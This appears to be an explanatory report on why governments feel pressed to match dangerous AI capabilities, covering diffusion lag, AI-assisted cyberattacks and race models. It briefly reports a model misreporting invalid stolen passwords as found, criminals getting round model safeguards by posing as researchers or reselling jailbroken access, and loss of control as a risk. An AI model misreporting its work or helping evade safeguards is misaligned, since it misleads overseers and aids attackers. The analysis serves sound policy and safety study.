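# When dangerous AI spreads to malicious actors: why governments feel pressed to match it, and what follows

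## What is the problem, in plain terms?

Some abilities of artificial intelligence (AI) systems are dangerous both because people can use them to do harm and because the systems' operators may not be able to control them. When criminals, hostile states or reckless companies seem about to acquire such an ability, law-abiding governments come under pressure to build or buy it too, sometimes before anyone knows how to make it safe.

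Suppose a company has an AI system that searches software for flaws and writes the code to exploit them. Whoever runs it can break into other people's computers. The company lends the system only to firms that will use it to repair their own products. Security analysts expect a criminal group to have an equally capable system within months. The government has to decide now whether to build its own.

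Something close to this happened in April 2026, when the AI company Anthropic kept its model Claude Mythos Preview from general release. Quartz (2026) reported the company's claim that the model could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled human researchers. The restriction was meant to give the software industry time to prepare, according to Willison (2026) in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*. That time looked short because Anthropic expected frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time, to improve substantially over the next few months.

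If the government in the example builds a system, its engineers can look for security holes in the software that hospitals and power companies run, and its intelligence services gain a way into foreign networks. But it also has a second dangerous system to guard, and foreign governments will wonder what the system is for. If the government doesn't build one, it depends on one company's good conduct and on repairs that may not be finished in time.

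### The basic terms

A *risky capability* is something an AI system can do that is dangerous both if someone misuses it and if the system escapes its operators' control. *Misuse* is harm that a system does while obeying a malicious operator, as when the criminal group tells the flaw-finding system to lock a hospital's records and it does so. *Loss of control* is harm that a system does against the intentions of whoever runs it, as when a government technician sets the system to test one network and it breaks into others. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) also separates these dangers, and adds competitive pressure and organisational accidents as further sources of catastrophe. The two can overlap, since one danger the paper lists is a person deliberately releasing an AI agent that nobody controls.

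Lawmakers already treat loss of control as a separate category. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) notes that California's Senate Bill 53 includes it among the "critical safety incidents" that frontier developers should identify and report. The code of practice for general-purpose AI under the European Union's AI Act lists it as a systemic risk.

A *dual-use technology* has both harmful and beneficial uses. Finding software flaws is a clear example, because attackers and repair teams both start by looking for them. Anthropic attributes its model's strength in security to a general skill with code, so a developer may create a model that can hack without intending to. Restricting such a technology can also hinder its beneficial uses. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), safeguards that refuse too many requests about hacking can hamper the people who defend networks,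 since helpful and harmful requests often look alike.

In an *arms race*, rivals add to their weapons because the others are adding to theirs. This can happen even if none of them is aggressive. The usual explanation is the *security dilemma*, a term John Herz coined in *Idealist Internationalism and the Security Dilemma* (1950). Groups that live side by side with no authority above them have reason to fear attack, so each gathers power to protect itself. The others see that power, feel less safe and prepare for the worst. Herz wrote of "groups or individuals" as well as states, which matters here because the parties include companies and gangs. The Quincy Institute's *Does Anyone Still Understand the ‘Security Dilemma’?* describes the result as a spiral of hostility that leaves neither side better off than before.

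How intense the spiral becomes depends partly on the *offence-defence balance*, which is how much a defender must spend or do to cancel a given effort by an attacker. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) measures this by whether a state must spend more or less than a dollar on defence for each dollar the other side spends on forces that could attack. If fifty cents is enough, a defender can offset a rival's extra $100 million in attacking forces with $50 million. Any response from the rival is smaller still, and the exchange settles down. If the defender needs two dollars for every one, buying attacking weapons starts to look like the better bargain.

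Jervis also asked whether an observer can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones. Where the difference is visible, a peaceful state can arm without frightening its neighbours, for example by building fortresses, which cannot be moved across a border. But an outsider who learns that a government has a flaw-finding system cannot tell whether its staff use it to patch software or to break into it.

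In software, it is unsettled whether AI favors attackers or defenders. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* ties the outcome to choices about who gets access to models, what research receives funding and what standards govern deployment. Attackers can use AI tools that work only some of the time, but the report notes that defenders who operate critical systems need proof that a tool is reliable before they adopt it, and there is no standard way to supply that proof.

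A government can either match or counter a risky capability that someone else has. *Matching* means building or acquiring the same capability. *Countering* means responding in other ways, such as patching, detection, arrests, cutting off supplies or reaching an agreement. In the example, a government that trains its own flaw-finding system is matching, and one that pays software makers to repair their products faster is countering. Borrowing the careful company's system for repairs falls in between. The government gets the benefit of the search without adding another developer, but its staff then have a dangerous tool.

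### Four kinds of user

Criminals mostly want money, which they can get by breaking into a network and selling its data or holding its files for ransom. Police restrain them, as does their dependence on other people's services. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes experimental malware that contacts an outside AI service while it runs. The provider can disrupt this malware by suspending the attacker's account, and current models are too large to pack inside the malware instead. But a provider can't cut off a group that runs its own copy of an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter.

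A few malicious groups, such as doomsday cults, want destruction more than money. The threat of prison does little to restrain them, and physical obstacles do more. In *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026) judge that AI help with planning will probably lead to more attempted and more successful terrorist attacks. They rate more severe attacks as only a realistic possibility, because an attacker with a good plan still has to do most of the practical work.

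Companies want revenue and a lead over their competitors. Regulators, lawsuits and worried customers restrain them, but competition weakens that restraint. A commercial user can do serious damage without meaning to. Hendrycks and colleagues give the example of a research team that publishes an AI system with biological skills, hoping to save lives, and so gives a stranger a weapon. One team can release such a system even though most other teams may have judged it too dangerous.

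Political users are rulers, parties and officials who want to win or keep power. Hendrycks and colleagues list propaganda, censorship and surveillance as uses, and a system that finds software flaws would also let these users break into the phones of opponents and journalists. Courts, elections and a free press can restrain them, but these are weakest where rulers would most like to use such tools. Political users complicate any argument for matching, because a system that a lawful government acquires against criminals is also available to the next set of officials.

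Military users want to win wars and to avoid surprise. The chain of command, the laws of war and a practical dislike of unpredictable weapons give them reasons for caution. War weakens these restraints. Kempkey and colleagues describe how time pressure and shortages during a conflict could push commanders to field an AI system before it is reliable. They call this plausible but highly conditional. It depends largely on how much the safety measures reduce speed and capability, and on whether commanders care more about that loss than about predictable behaviour.

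### Three reasons for matching

Governments tend to treat three reasons for matching malicious actors' AI as one: to defend, to deter and to be first. Each reason depends on different facts, so evidence for one may not support the others.

A government that matches *to defend* believes that owning the capability will stop or blunt attacks. For this to hold, the system must do more for defence than the same money would do elsewhere. That is sometimes true of systems that find software flaws, since a defender who finds a flaw first can fix it. But the benefit comes from finding and fixing flaws, so it doesn't justify building the part of the system that breaks in, except perhaps to prove that a flaw is real. Nor does it justify building a new system if an existing one is for hire. Fixes also protect machines only once they are installed, and a hospital might take a year to install them.

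Jervis argues that even a peaceful state will want offensive arms under any of three conditions: defence is too expensive because the offence has a great advantage, the state must win back lost territory, or it must be able to attack the enemy, such as to end a war or honour a promise to an ally. A criminal break-in meets the first condition at most. Jervis adds that states with a margin of safety can wait, since they will survive being wrong about a rival and "need not match" its arms in peacetime. Backups and spare systems give a country such a margin against hacking, so they are an alternative to matching as well as a precaution.

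Matching *to deter* works by making the rival fear what would follow an attack. Nuclear weapons are the standard case. Jervis explains that a nuclear attack makes no sense, even though nobody can repel it, because the attacker would be destroyed in turn. The argument carries over to AI only if the government can find out who attacked it, the attacker owns something that the government's system can reach and that it would hate to lose, and the attacker knows about the system and believes the government would use it. Even then, the threat need not come from the same kind of weapon. A government that can name the attacker may do as well with sanctions, arrests or ordinary military force, so anyone arguing for matching has to explain why those would fail.

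The wish *to be first* leads to *pre-emptive development*, in which a government builds a risky system early because it expects someone else to build one. It hopes that leading will let it set the terms for everyone else. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) examines a version of this reasoning from the writer Leopold Aschenbrenner. He argued in 2024 that the United States should stay well ahead of China, because a country with a healthy lead can use part of it to make its systems safe and can then negotiate an international safety regime from a position of strength.

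Rendall and colleagues reply that the plan needs a good deal of luck. China must not start a war to prevent the American breakthrough. The United States must then be able to win China's consent, or disarm it, without unacceptable losses. American leaders must want to use their lead to improve safety, and they must not turn the new power on their own citizens. Espionage could erase the lead in any case. This dispute is about superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human being, and the stakes with a flaw-finding system are lower. In the opening example, the company got there first, so the government can now gain only a few months' start on the criminals. Those months are valuable for defence because they give time to repair software.

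### Why this is harder than an ordinary arms race

A risky AI capability can harm the government that built it without any enemy taking part. Artillery also carries some risk of accidents in its depots, but guns don't move on their own. Rendall and colleagues write that rivals in past arms races could also be overtaken or stumble into war, but did not face the new danger of losing control to systems more intelligent than themselves. How likely that is remains in dispute. They quote a 2023 review by the researcher Rose Hadshar, who found it hard to be extremely confident either that AI systems seeking power against human wishes pose a large existential risk or that they pose none. A flaw-finding system could do a great deal of damage without threatening humanity's existence. Theft is a further danger to the owner, since each new copy in a government laboratory is another that a criminal group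 might steal.

A government that hurries to match a rival's AI raises the odds that its own system will fail. According to Rendall and colleagues, developing highly capable AI without regard for safety is faster and easier than developing it safely, and a race takes time and staff away from safety research. The government will also struggle to know when it has caught up. It can count a rival's missiles and aircraft by satellite, but tests of AI ability are imprecise, so officials who fear falling behind can always find a reason to keep going.

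The other difficulty is the nature of the rivals. States have ended or slowed arms races by agreement, but this requires parties that can sign, admit inspectors and control their own people. A criminal gang can do none of this, and if the police break it up, another may take its place. A government also gains nothing by reassuring a gang. The security dilemma traps parties that would all prefer to be left in peace, and a gang that lives by extortion is not one of them. Jervis gives the example of a householder who puts bars on the windows, which need alarm only criminals. Measures to counter a gang are often equally unthreatening to everyone else. Matching the gang's weapon can alarm other governments, because they can see the new weapon but cannot be sure that it is meant only for gangs. A system that a government builds against criminals can therefore start a security dilemma with a neighbour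 that wanted no quarrel.

Agreement among cautious parties may not be enough either. Rendall and colleagues warn of the "unilateralist's curse", in which the least cautious of many parties determines the outcome for all because any one of them can act alone. The further the capability spreads, the more parties can do so. Kempkey and colleagues say that every danger they trace from smaller states and armed groups depends on those actors obtaining sufficiently capable AI, and they decline to forecast when that will happen.

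## How fast does a dangerous AI capability reach malicious actors, and what have they done with it?

In mid-2026, the best AI models that anyone could download were about as good at hacking as the leading commercial models from four to seven months earlier. That gap is one measure of the *diffusion lag*, the time between a capability's first appearance at a leading developer and its availability to malicious actors. For a government that must choose between matching a capability and countering it, the lag is the time left to repair software before criminals can search it for flaws with similar tools. The lag can be much shorter than four months, because a criminal who steals a model or gets around its safeguards doesn't have to wait for a downloadable one.

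### How a capability spreads

The slowest route is to train a similar model from scratch, though this gets cheaper over time. For example, training an image-recognition program to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, according to *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023).

Running a trained model can be cheap too. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by the United Kingdom's AI Security Institute in July 2026, compares the cost of long simulated attacks. An attack that used 100 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes, cost about $85 with either of two Anthropic models. At advertised prices, it cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, both Chinese open-weight models.

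An open-weight release publishes a model's parameters, the numbers it learned in training. This spreads a capability faster, because the developer has already paid for the training. A developer that keeps the parameters private can watch for misuse, ban users and withdraw the model, but AISI points out that publishing them permanently ends these options. Developers can still train an open-weight model to refuse harmful requests, but people who have the parameters can often undo that training easily. When AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested the open-weight model Kimi K3, its safeguards didn't block offensive hacking work, according to The Decoder.

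Defenders also benefit from open release. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that the AI company Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's experimental agents broke into its systems in July 2026. Papadatos, a critic of open release quoted in the article, responds that attackers adapt faster, since a hospital can't change its tactics in a week the way a ransomware gang can.

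A thief who copies a frontier model's parameters gets the newest capability at once. Pilz and colleagues name competitors, states and major terrorist groups as possible thieves. But in February 2026, Google (2026) said it had not seen the most advanced hacking groups, which usually work for states, attack frontier models directly. It had often seen private firms try to extract models. Extraction, also called distillation, means putting many questions to a model and training a second model on the answers. The second model imitates the first and may lack some of its skills.

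People can also misuse a closed model by getting around its safeguards, the training and filters that make it refuse harmful requests. Google has seen users pose as students or researchers to obtain restricted information. Some criminals sell this kind of access. One service, Xanthorox, claims to have its own model, but Google found that it relies on commercial models whose safeguards its operators have evaded. Its customers can use a recent model almost as soon as it is released, but they lose access if the developer finds and closes the accounts behind the service.

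The remaining route is unauthorised access. A developer may limit a model to approved customers, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview, but anyone who takes over a customer's account can use the model too. Hindustan Times' *Threat actors using AI to mount cyberattacks, often without human help* describes an underground trade in stolen access to powerful models, which Google calls "LLMjacking". SecurityBrief describes an intruder who entered an organisation's cloud account, switched on AI services there and applied for more computing power to keep them running. Neither article says that the criminals reached a model restricted for its hacking ability, but both show that a restriction depends on how well every approved customer protects its passwords.

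### Why leading developers still get there first

Falling costs might seem to let small groups catch up with large companies. Pilz and colleagues argue that large companies will usually stay ahead, because the same improvements help them too. They treat a model's performance, *p*, as a function of the money spent on computing to train it, *i*:

p = f(i)

The function *f* depends on hardware prices, which determine how many calculations a dollar buys, and on the quality of the algorithms, which determines how much performance those calculations produce. Both improve over time, so next year's *f* gives a higher performance *p* for every budget.

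This has two effects. More people can afford a given level of performance, which the paper calls the *access effect*, and a given budget buys better performance, which it calls the *performance effect*. Pilz and colleagues illustrate them with a large company, a smaller firm and an individual who all want some capability X. The company's model reaches X first, followed by the firm's and eventually the individual's as costs fall. By the time the individual has X, the company's budget buys a model well beyond it.

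Suppose a company spends $100 million to train a system that can find software flaws. If the cost of training a system to a given performance falls sixfold each year, the same system would cost about $17 million to train after one year, $2.8 million after two and $0.5 million after three. If the cost falls threefold each year, the figures are $33 million, $11 million and $3.7 million. A gang with $1 million to spend could afford to train the system after a little over two and a half years in the sixfold case, and a little over four in the threefold case.

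The company benefits too. If it spends another $100 million in the third year, it gets a model that would have cost $21.6 billion at the start at the sixfold rate, or $2.7 billion at the threefold rate.

The true rate at which training costs fall is uncertain. In the image-recognition example, they fell nearly fourfold a year. OpenAI's language model GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million to train in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic claimed to match its performance for a tenth of the price, a fall of about threefold a year. Pilz and colleagues also report that AI chips doubled in performance per dollar about every two years. If that pace still holds, a sixfold annual fall in costs would require algorithms to become more than four times as efficient every year. All these figures are several years old and may not fit the newest general-purpose models. They also leave out the engineers,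 whom a gang may find harder to get than the computers.

The lead that large developers hold can shrink or disappear. Programs that read handwritten digits have been more than 99% accurate since the early 2000s, so a bigger budget now improves them very little and smaller developers can catch up. Pilz and colleagues call this a performance ceiling. Some dangerous abilities may also need little computing. They give the example of AlphaFold, a specialised model that predicts the shapes of proteins, which took about a thousandth of the computing that GPT-3 did. A similar tool could help someone design a biological weapon. Developers may also overlook a dangerous ability until a model is on sale, in which case malicious actors can get it without any delay.

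Where the lead lasts, defenders can use the stronger model to repair software before attackers have a comparable one. But the lead helps less where attack is much easier than defence. Pilz and colleagues note that even a very capable protein model may not find a cure for a toxic agent developed with a weaker one.

### How long the lag is now

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed models by four months on average since January. Epoch compares models using an index that combines their results on many tests. The average gap on this index was 8 points, about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

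AISI compared the hacking abilities of open and closed models in two ways. It first gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks in areas such as finding flaws, analysing programs and breaking codes. Eighteen of the tasks suited someone with a technical background but little security experience, and eight called for an expert with at least ten years in the field. GLM-5.2 did about as well at every level of difficulty as the strongest closed models from four months before it. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched a model from five months before it.

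The other comparison was "The Last Ones", a simulated attack on a company network. Security experts built a network of about 20 machines in four sections and planted flaws in it. The attack had 32 steps, which a model had to complete in sequence without human help, starting from the point where an intruder has just got into the network. AISI estimated that a human expert would need about 20 hours to finish. Each model had ten runs of up to 100 million tokens each, and AISI averaged the number of steps it completed.

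GLM-5.2 got about as far as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, released nearly seven months earlier. It matched the newer Opus 4.6 until step 11, then stalled. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had come out seven months earlier and wasn't the best hacking model even then. AISI considers these results weaker evidence than those from the short tasks because it had fewer simulated networks to test on. It also can't tell whether a model stalled because it lacked the hacking skill for the next step or lost track of a long plan.

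| Who measured | When published | What they tested | Lag of open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | General ability | 4 months on average |
| AISI | July 2026 | Short hacking tasks | 4 to 5 months |
| AISI | July 2026 | Simulated network attack | Nearly 7 months for the best model |
| Epoch AI | October 2026 | Hacking ability | 6 to 7 months |

AISI had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025, so on its tests the gap had narrowed by the following summer. The October estimate, from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, doesn't show the gap narrowing further. Epoch used different tests and a newer model, GLM-5.3, so the difference between its estimate and AISI's isn't good evidence of a trend.

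Even a lag of a few months can leave a model far behind when AI is improving quickly. AISI also measures the length of the tasks an AI system can complete reliably, based on how long they would take a human expert. According to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, the institute estimated in February 2026 that this length had been doubling every 4.7 months for hacking tasks. At that pace, a model four to seven months behind could handle tasks roughly 35% to 55% as long as the leading model's. Progress also comes in jumps. In April 2026, AISI saw some of the largest it had ever recorded, from Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, and said that its lag figures couldn't be used to predict whether open-weight models would repeat them.

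By late July, open-weight models apparently hadn't caught up with the newest frontier models at hacking. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) places Kimi K3 significantly below them. CAISI reached the same judgement about GLM-5.2, although it was probably the most capable open-weight model at hacking when it came out.

A model doesn't have to match the frontier to be useful to a criminal. *AI's 'middle class' has gotten dramatically better at hacking* (Johnson, 2026) reports tests by XBOW, which sells automated security testing. By August 2026, mid-priced models could mostly complete moderately complex, multi-step tasks that they had got lost in six months earlier. The models included GLM-5.2 and cheaper commercial models from xAI, Anthropic and Meta. Albert Ziegler, XBOW's head of AI, said that their low price let users give them more time,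 and that they could then overtake a frontier model.

An attacker can make up for a model's low success rate by running it repeatedly. If the model succeeds at a task one time in five and each attempt is independent, ten attempts give an 89% chance of at least one success. An attacker can more easily afford ten attempts at $1.19 each than at $85 each.

But repetition works best when failure has no consequences, and failed attempts on a real network can alert its owners. AISI's simulated networks had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so they probably make an attack on a well-defended company look easier than it is. However, AISI didn't tune the open-weight models to perform their best, so it may have slightly underestimated what a determined group could do.

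### What malicious actors have done

The best-known case of AI-assisted espionage involves GTG-1002, Anthropic's name for a group it believes the Chinese government sponsors. Anthropic reported in November 2025 that the group had used the company's model, Claude, to break into other organisations' networks. According to the summary in *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*, the attackers divided the operation into smaller tasks and automated 80 to 90% of it. People still chose the targets and approved the most important steps. Anthropic, the only source for any of these figures, said that the group targeted about thirty organisations and got into only a few, and that Claude sometimes reported finding passwords that didn't work.

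Criminals with little skill have used AI as well. In January 2025, the security company Check Point reported that a ransomware gang called FunkSec had claimed more than 85 victims in the previous month. Its members seemed inexperienced, and Check Point thought they had probably used AI to help write their malware. Some of the data the gang claimed to have stolen had already appeared in older leaks, so it may have had fewer real victims. The case is therefore weaker evidence that AI helps beginners do much damage than that it helps them make working tools.

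Later reports describe more automation. In May 2026 Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* described a shift from early experiments to "industrial-scale" use. ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI* describes a case the same Google team published in September, in which attackers took over a cloud computer and used AI agents to plan, build and run a mass password-theft campaign, all in less than six hours. In November the security company Acronis described a single operator who had connected more than ten AI models to hacking tools. According to Help Net Security's *Over 575 malicious OpenClaw skills delivered malware to Windows and macOS* (2026), the operator gave the agents tasks through messaging apps, and the targets included emergency services in Taiwan and universities in Thailand.

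On November 16, 2026, Google reported that its researchers had found an exposed server with a system called exploit_agent, which used several AI models to find software flaws, write attacks and carry them out. Khaama Press' *Autonomous Cyberattacks* reports that Google had never before seen attackers automate both finding and exploiting flaws without human involvement. The operators seemed interested in French media, entertainment and education websites.

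Software makers had already fixed most of the flaws that exploit_agent looked for. When a company publishes a security update, an AI system can compare the old code with the new, work out what was wrong and write an attack for machines that haven't installed the update. This is easier than finding an unknown flaw, and it doesn't require a frontier model. Epoch AI's researchers used the open-weight GLM-5.3 to turn Firefox security fixes into working attacks on six releases of the browser, at roughly $1,000 each. The developers had published the fixes but hadn't yet sent them to users.

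John Hultquist, the chief analyst of Google's threat team, said that attackers still mostly go after known problems, but much faster and on a larger scale. Coin Insider's *Google Warns of Increasingly Autonomous AI-Powered Cyberattacks* adds that Google did not claim to have seen a fully autonomous intrusion. Automated tools can also leave recognisable traces that make some attacks easier to detect. This favours countering, because a hospital that installs updates promptly is protected against most of these attacks whoever owns the better AI system. Because attackers now move faster, a year's delay in installing an update has become much more dangerous.

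AI has played a smaller part in political influence campaigns. In October 2026 OpenAI banned accounts from Russia and Iran that had used ChatGPT in two of them. The Russian operators had set up a fake research centre aimed at Latin America, with local employees who apparently didn't know whom they worked for. They also tricked schools in Peru into holding events about a controversial Ukrainian nationalist. One event led to a Polish news story and then to a public response from a member of the European Parliament. OpenAI rated the campaign's impact five out of six, the highest score of any it had disrupted, according to Business Today's *OpenAI bans Russian and Iranian accounts over AI powered fake news campaigns*.

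AI did only a small part of the work behind that score. KJZZ's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) reports that the Russian operators mostly used ChatGPT to write reports to their superiors, which helped OpenAI catch them. They also claimed credit for events they hadn't caused. The Iranian operators relied on AI more heavily. CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence operation* reports that they placed nearly 100 articles with about a dozen news outlets under the names of seven invented journalists. OpenAI found little evidence that people engaged with their mass-produced comments. In both operations, false stories reached more people through established news outlets than through fake social media accounts.

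### How much the record can show

These cases don't show how common AI misuse is. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, and presents them as its most notable cases rather than typical ones. A company can see what people do on its own service, but not what a gang does with an open-weight model on the gang's own computers. Several of the reports also come from firms that sell protection against the threats they describe. The record may therefore exaggerate some dangers and miss others.

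The attackers in Anthropic's report used the company's ordinary models. Apart from one attempt at distillation, no case involved its most capable classes, Fable and Mythos. This is encouraging for the policy of restriction, since it is consistent with the view that the strongest capabilities hadn't yet reached malicious actors through Anthropic's service. But we would see the same pattern if the most careful attackers had escaped notice.

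An American police official gave a similar picture in July 2026. FedScoop's *FBI sees Anthropic's Mythos as a law enforcement challenge* quotes Todd Hemmen, a deputy assistant director at the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI), on the ability of Anthropic's Mythos models to find and exploit unknown flaws. "We haven't seen this operationalized at scale," he said, though he expected that it would happen. He was speaking only about this ability, so criminals' use of AI for espionage and password theft in the previous months doesn't contradict him. Google's discovery of exploit_agent four months later is closer to what he described, but exploit_agent was a single system that worked mainly from published fixes.

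The evidence is thinner for biological weapons, where the possible harm is greater. In the only randomised trial of its kind, researchers tested whether AI models from mid-2025 helped 153 novices do practical laboratory work. They found no significant effect, which is somewhat reassuring about the models of that time.

But a trial of this size can detect only a fairly large effect. If half of the novices had AI and half didn't, and 50% of those without it succeeded at a task, about 66% of those with it would have to succeed for the difference to be significant by the usual statistical test. Nobody appears to have published a comparable trial with 2026 models, so the result doesn't show what current models can do. The trial also tested only beginners, and experienced biologists might gain more or less from the same help.

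### The Five Eyes warning

On June 22, 2026, the heads of the cyber security agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence partnership of the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, issued a joint warning. They expected frontier models to surpass what the industry anticipated and to transform both attack and defence. "The timeline is not years, it is months," they wrote in the *Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Statement* (NSA, 2026).

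That is a forecast, and the agencies gave no data or probability for it, or say exactly what would happen within months. CyberScoop's *Intel agencies* reported that advanced hacking abilities would become broadly available to the public within the year, but those words do not appear in the statement. The agencies also said that AI was already lowering barriers for malicious actors, that adversaries were using it to work faster, and that the time between the discovery of a flaw and its exploitation was shrinking. They gave no figures or cases for these claims about the present either. They may have had secret evidence, but CyberScoop notes that they didn't specifically cite any.

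Public evidence supports parts of the agencies' warning. The lag of four to seven months that AISI reported a few weeks later makes "months" a reasonable estimate of how long an ordinary frontier hacking ability takes to reach an open-weight model, but it doesn't establish that the large jumps of April 2026 would spread as quickly. The Firefox experiment and Google's November report, both published after the warning, support the claim about flaws.

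A warning of "months" can easily become an argument for matching, because officials who believe it will feel they have no time to consider anything else. The agencies that issued it recommended countering. They told organisations to install updates faster, replace unsupported systems, limit access to important machines and rehearse their response to a break-in. They also urged defenders to use AI to find flaws and spot unusual activity.

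## Why would a government that prefers restraint build a risky system anyway?

A government can prefer that nobody build a risky AI system and still build one because it expects a rival to do so. The world would then be dangerous either way, and the government has to choose whether to have such a system itself. Researchers have modeled this reasoning mathematically using game theory, the study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide.

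The simplest explanation is the *prisoner's dilemma*, in which each side does better by arming, whatever the other does, but both end up worse off than if neither had armed. The forum post *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* gives nuclear weapons as an example. A country loses 1 point by building them but can take 2 points from its opponent if it gets them first. If it expects its opponent to build, it loses 1 point by building and 2 by holding back. If it expects its opponent to hold back, it gains 1 point by building and nothing by holding back. Building is therefore the better choice in both cases, even though each country loses 1 point if both build and nothing if neither does.

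This example leaves out the danger that a system will harm everyone, including its builder. Models of AI races include it. Most of these models concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most or all of the mental work people do, so some of their assumptions are a poor fit for a system that finds software flaws.

### How a race wears down safety

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, imagine several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Precautions slow a team down, so each team has to decide how much safety to give up for speed. The model has these variables:

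- *n* is the number of teams.
- *c* is a team's capability, a random number between 0 and a maximum, *μ*.
- *s* is the level of safety a team chooses, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
- *e* is enmity, from 0 (a team doesn't care who wins) to 1 (a rival's success is as bad as a disaster).

A team's score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI works with probability *s*, the winner's safety level, and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*, so the losing teams' precautions don't make it safer. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*.

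The maximum capability, *μ*, determines how much capability matters compared with risk-taking. Dropping every precaution adds 1 to a team's score. If *μ* is 1, the least capable team can match a fully cautious team of the highest capability by taking no precautions. If *μ* is 10, taking no precautions makes up for only a tenth of that difference in capability.

Armstrong and colleagues look for the *Nash equilibrium*, a set of choices in which no team can gain by changing only its own. Teams could reach one gradually, with each cutting its precautions a little in response to the others.

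Suppose that no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. All the teams then choose the same safety level, and each has a 1/*n* chance of winning. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount, *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*. Winning in place of a rival is worth *s* × *e* to the team, so it expects to gain *εse*/*μ*. But it has also added *ε* to the chance of disaster in the cases where it would have won anyway, which costs it *ε*/*n*. The gain and the cost are equal when

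s = μ / (e × n)

If this formula gives 1 or more, every team chooses complete safety. Otherwise, the chance of disaster is 1 − *μ*/(*en*). If enmity and *μ* are both 1, two teams each choose a safety level of 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams, it is 80%.

The result changes if the teams know more. A team that knows only its own capability, *x*, chooses a safety level of *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1), up to the maximum of 1, so the weakest teams take the biggest risks. If everyone's capability is public, the strongest team always wins. It chooses a safety level of *Δ*/*e*, again up to 1, where *Δ* is its lead over the second team. If it were any more careful, the second team would find it worthwhile to cut its own precautions and overtake.

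The table gives the chance of disaster for a few cases, calculated from these formulas.

| Teams | Enmity | Maximum capability (*μ*) | Nobody's capability known | Each team knows its own | Everyone's capability known |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 1 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
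| 5 | 1 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

More enmity always makes a disaster more likely. Adding teams usually does too, except when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters much more than risk-taking. With an enmity of 0.5 and a *μ* of 4, going from two teams to five lowers the chance of disaster from about 4.7% to 4.0%. The chance falls because only weak teams take risks in this case, and a weak team is less likely to win against four rivals than against one.

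The teams are safest when they know nothing about anyone's capability, because a team that learns it is weak, or only just ahead, has a reason to take fewer precautions. A government's spies could therefore make a race more dangerous by reporting accurately that a rival is close behind. But Armstrong and colleagues point out that secrecy can hinder the trust that teams need to reach an agreement.

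The number of teams matters most to a government considering whether to match, because entering the race would add one. But every team in this model is already racing and cannot stay out, so the model explains why a cautious team becomes less cautious after entering but doesn't explain why it would enter.

### Why a worse disaster may not stop the race

Tan (2025, revised May 2026) argues in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* that the severity of a possible disaster won't by itself stop countries from racing if the disaster would strike them all alike.

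A government that prefers restraint may still race if waiting would give up its chance of winning without making a disaster less likely. As an invented example, suppose that the winner gets a prize worth 100, and that the government has a 0.5 chance of winning if it races and none if it waits. Either way, there is a 0.2 chance of a disaster in which it would lose 1,000.

- Racing is worth 0.5 × 100 − 0.2 × 1,000 = −150.
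- Waiting is worth −0.2 × 1,000 = −200.

Both results are terrible, but racing is better by 50. If the harm from the disaster were 10,000, racing would be worth −1,950 and waiting −2,000, so the difference would still be 50. The government can't avoid the disaster by waiting, so the severity of the disaster gives it no reason to wait.

Tan's own model has two players, each able to deploy an AGI first. He calls the one that deploys the leader and the other the follower. The AGI is worth *V* if it is safe, which has a probability of *π*. If it isn't, each player suffers a loss of *D*. The leader has also spent *I* on deployment, and the follower gets a share, *S*, of the prize. Their expected payoffs are

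Leader = (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

Follower = SπV − (1 − π)D

The expected loss from disaster, (1 − *π*)*D*, appears in both lines. When Tan sets the two payoffs equal to find the point at which a player would rather lead than follow, the loss cancels out:

V = I / ((1 − 2S)π)

A player deploys as soon as the AGI is worth more than this, however large *D* is. A player that cared only about coming out ahead, with no rival to fear, would wait until the leader's payoff was above zero. This happens at a higher value:

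V = (I + (1 − π)D) / ((1 − S)π)

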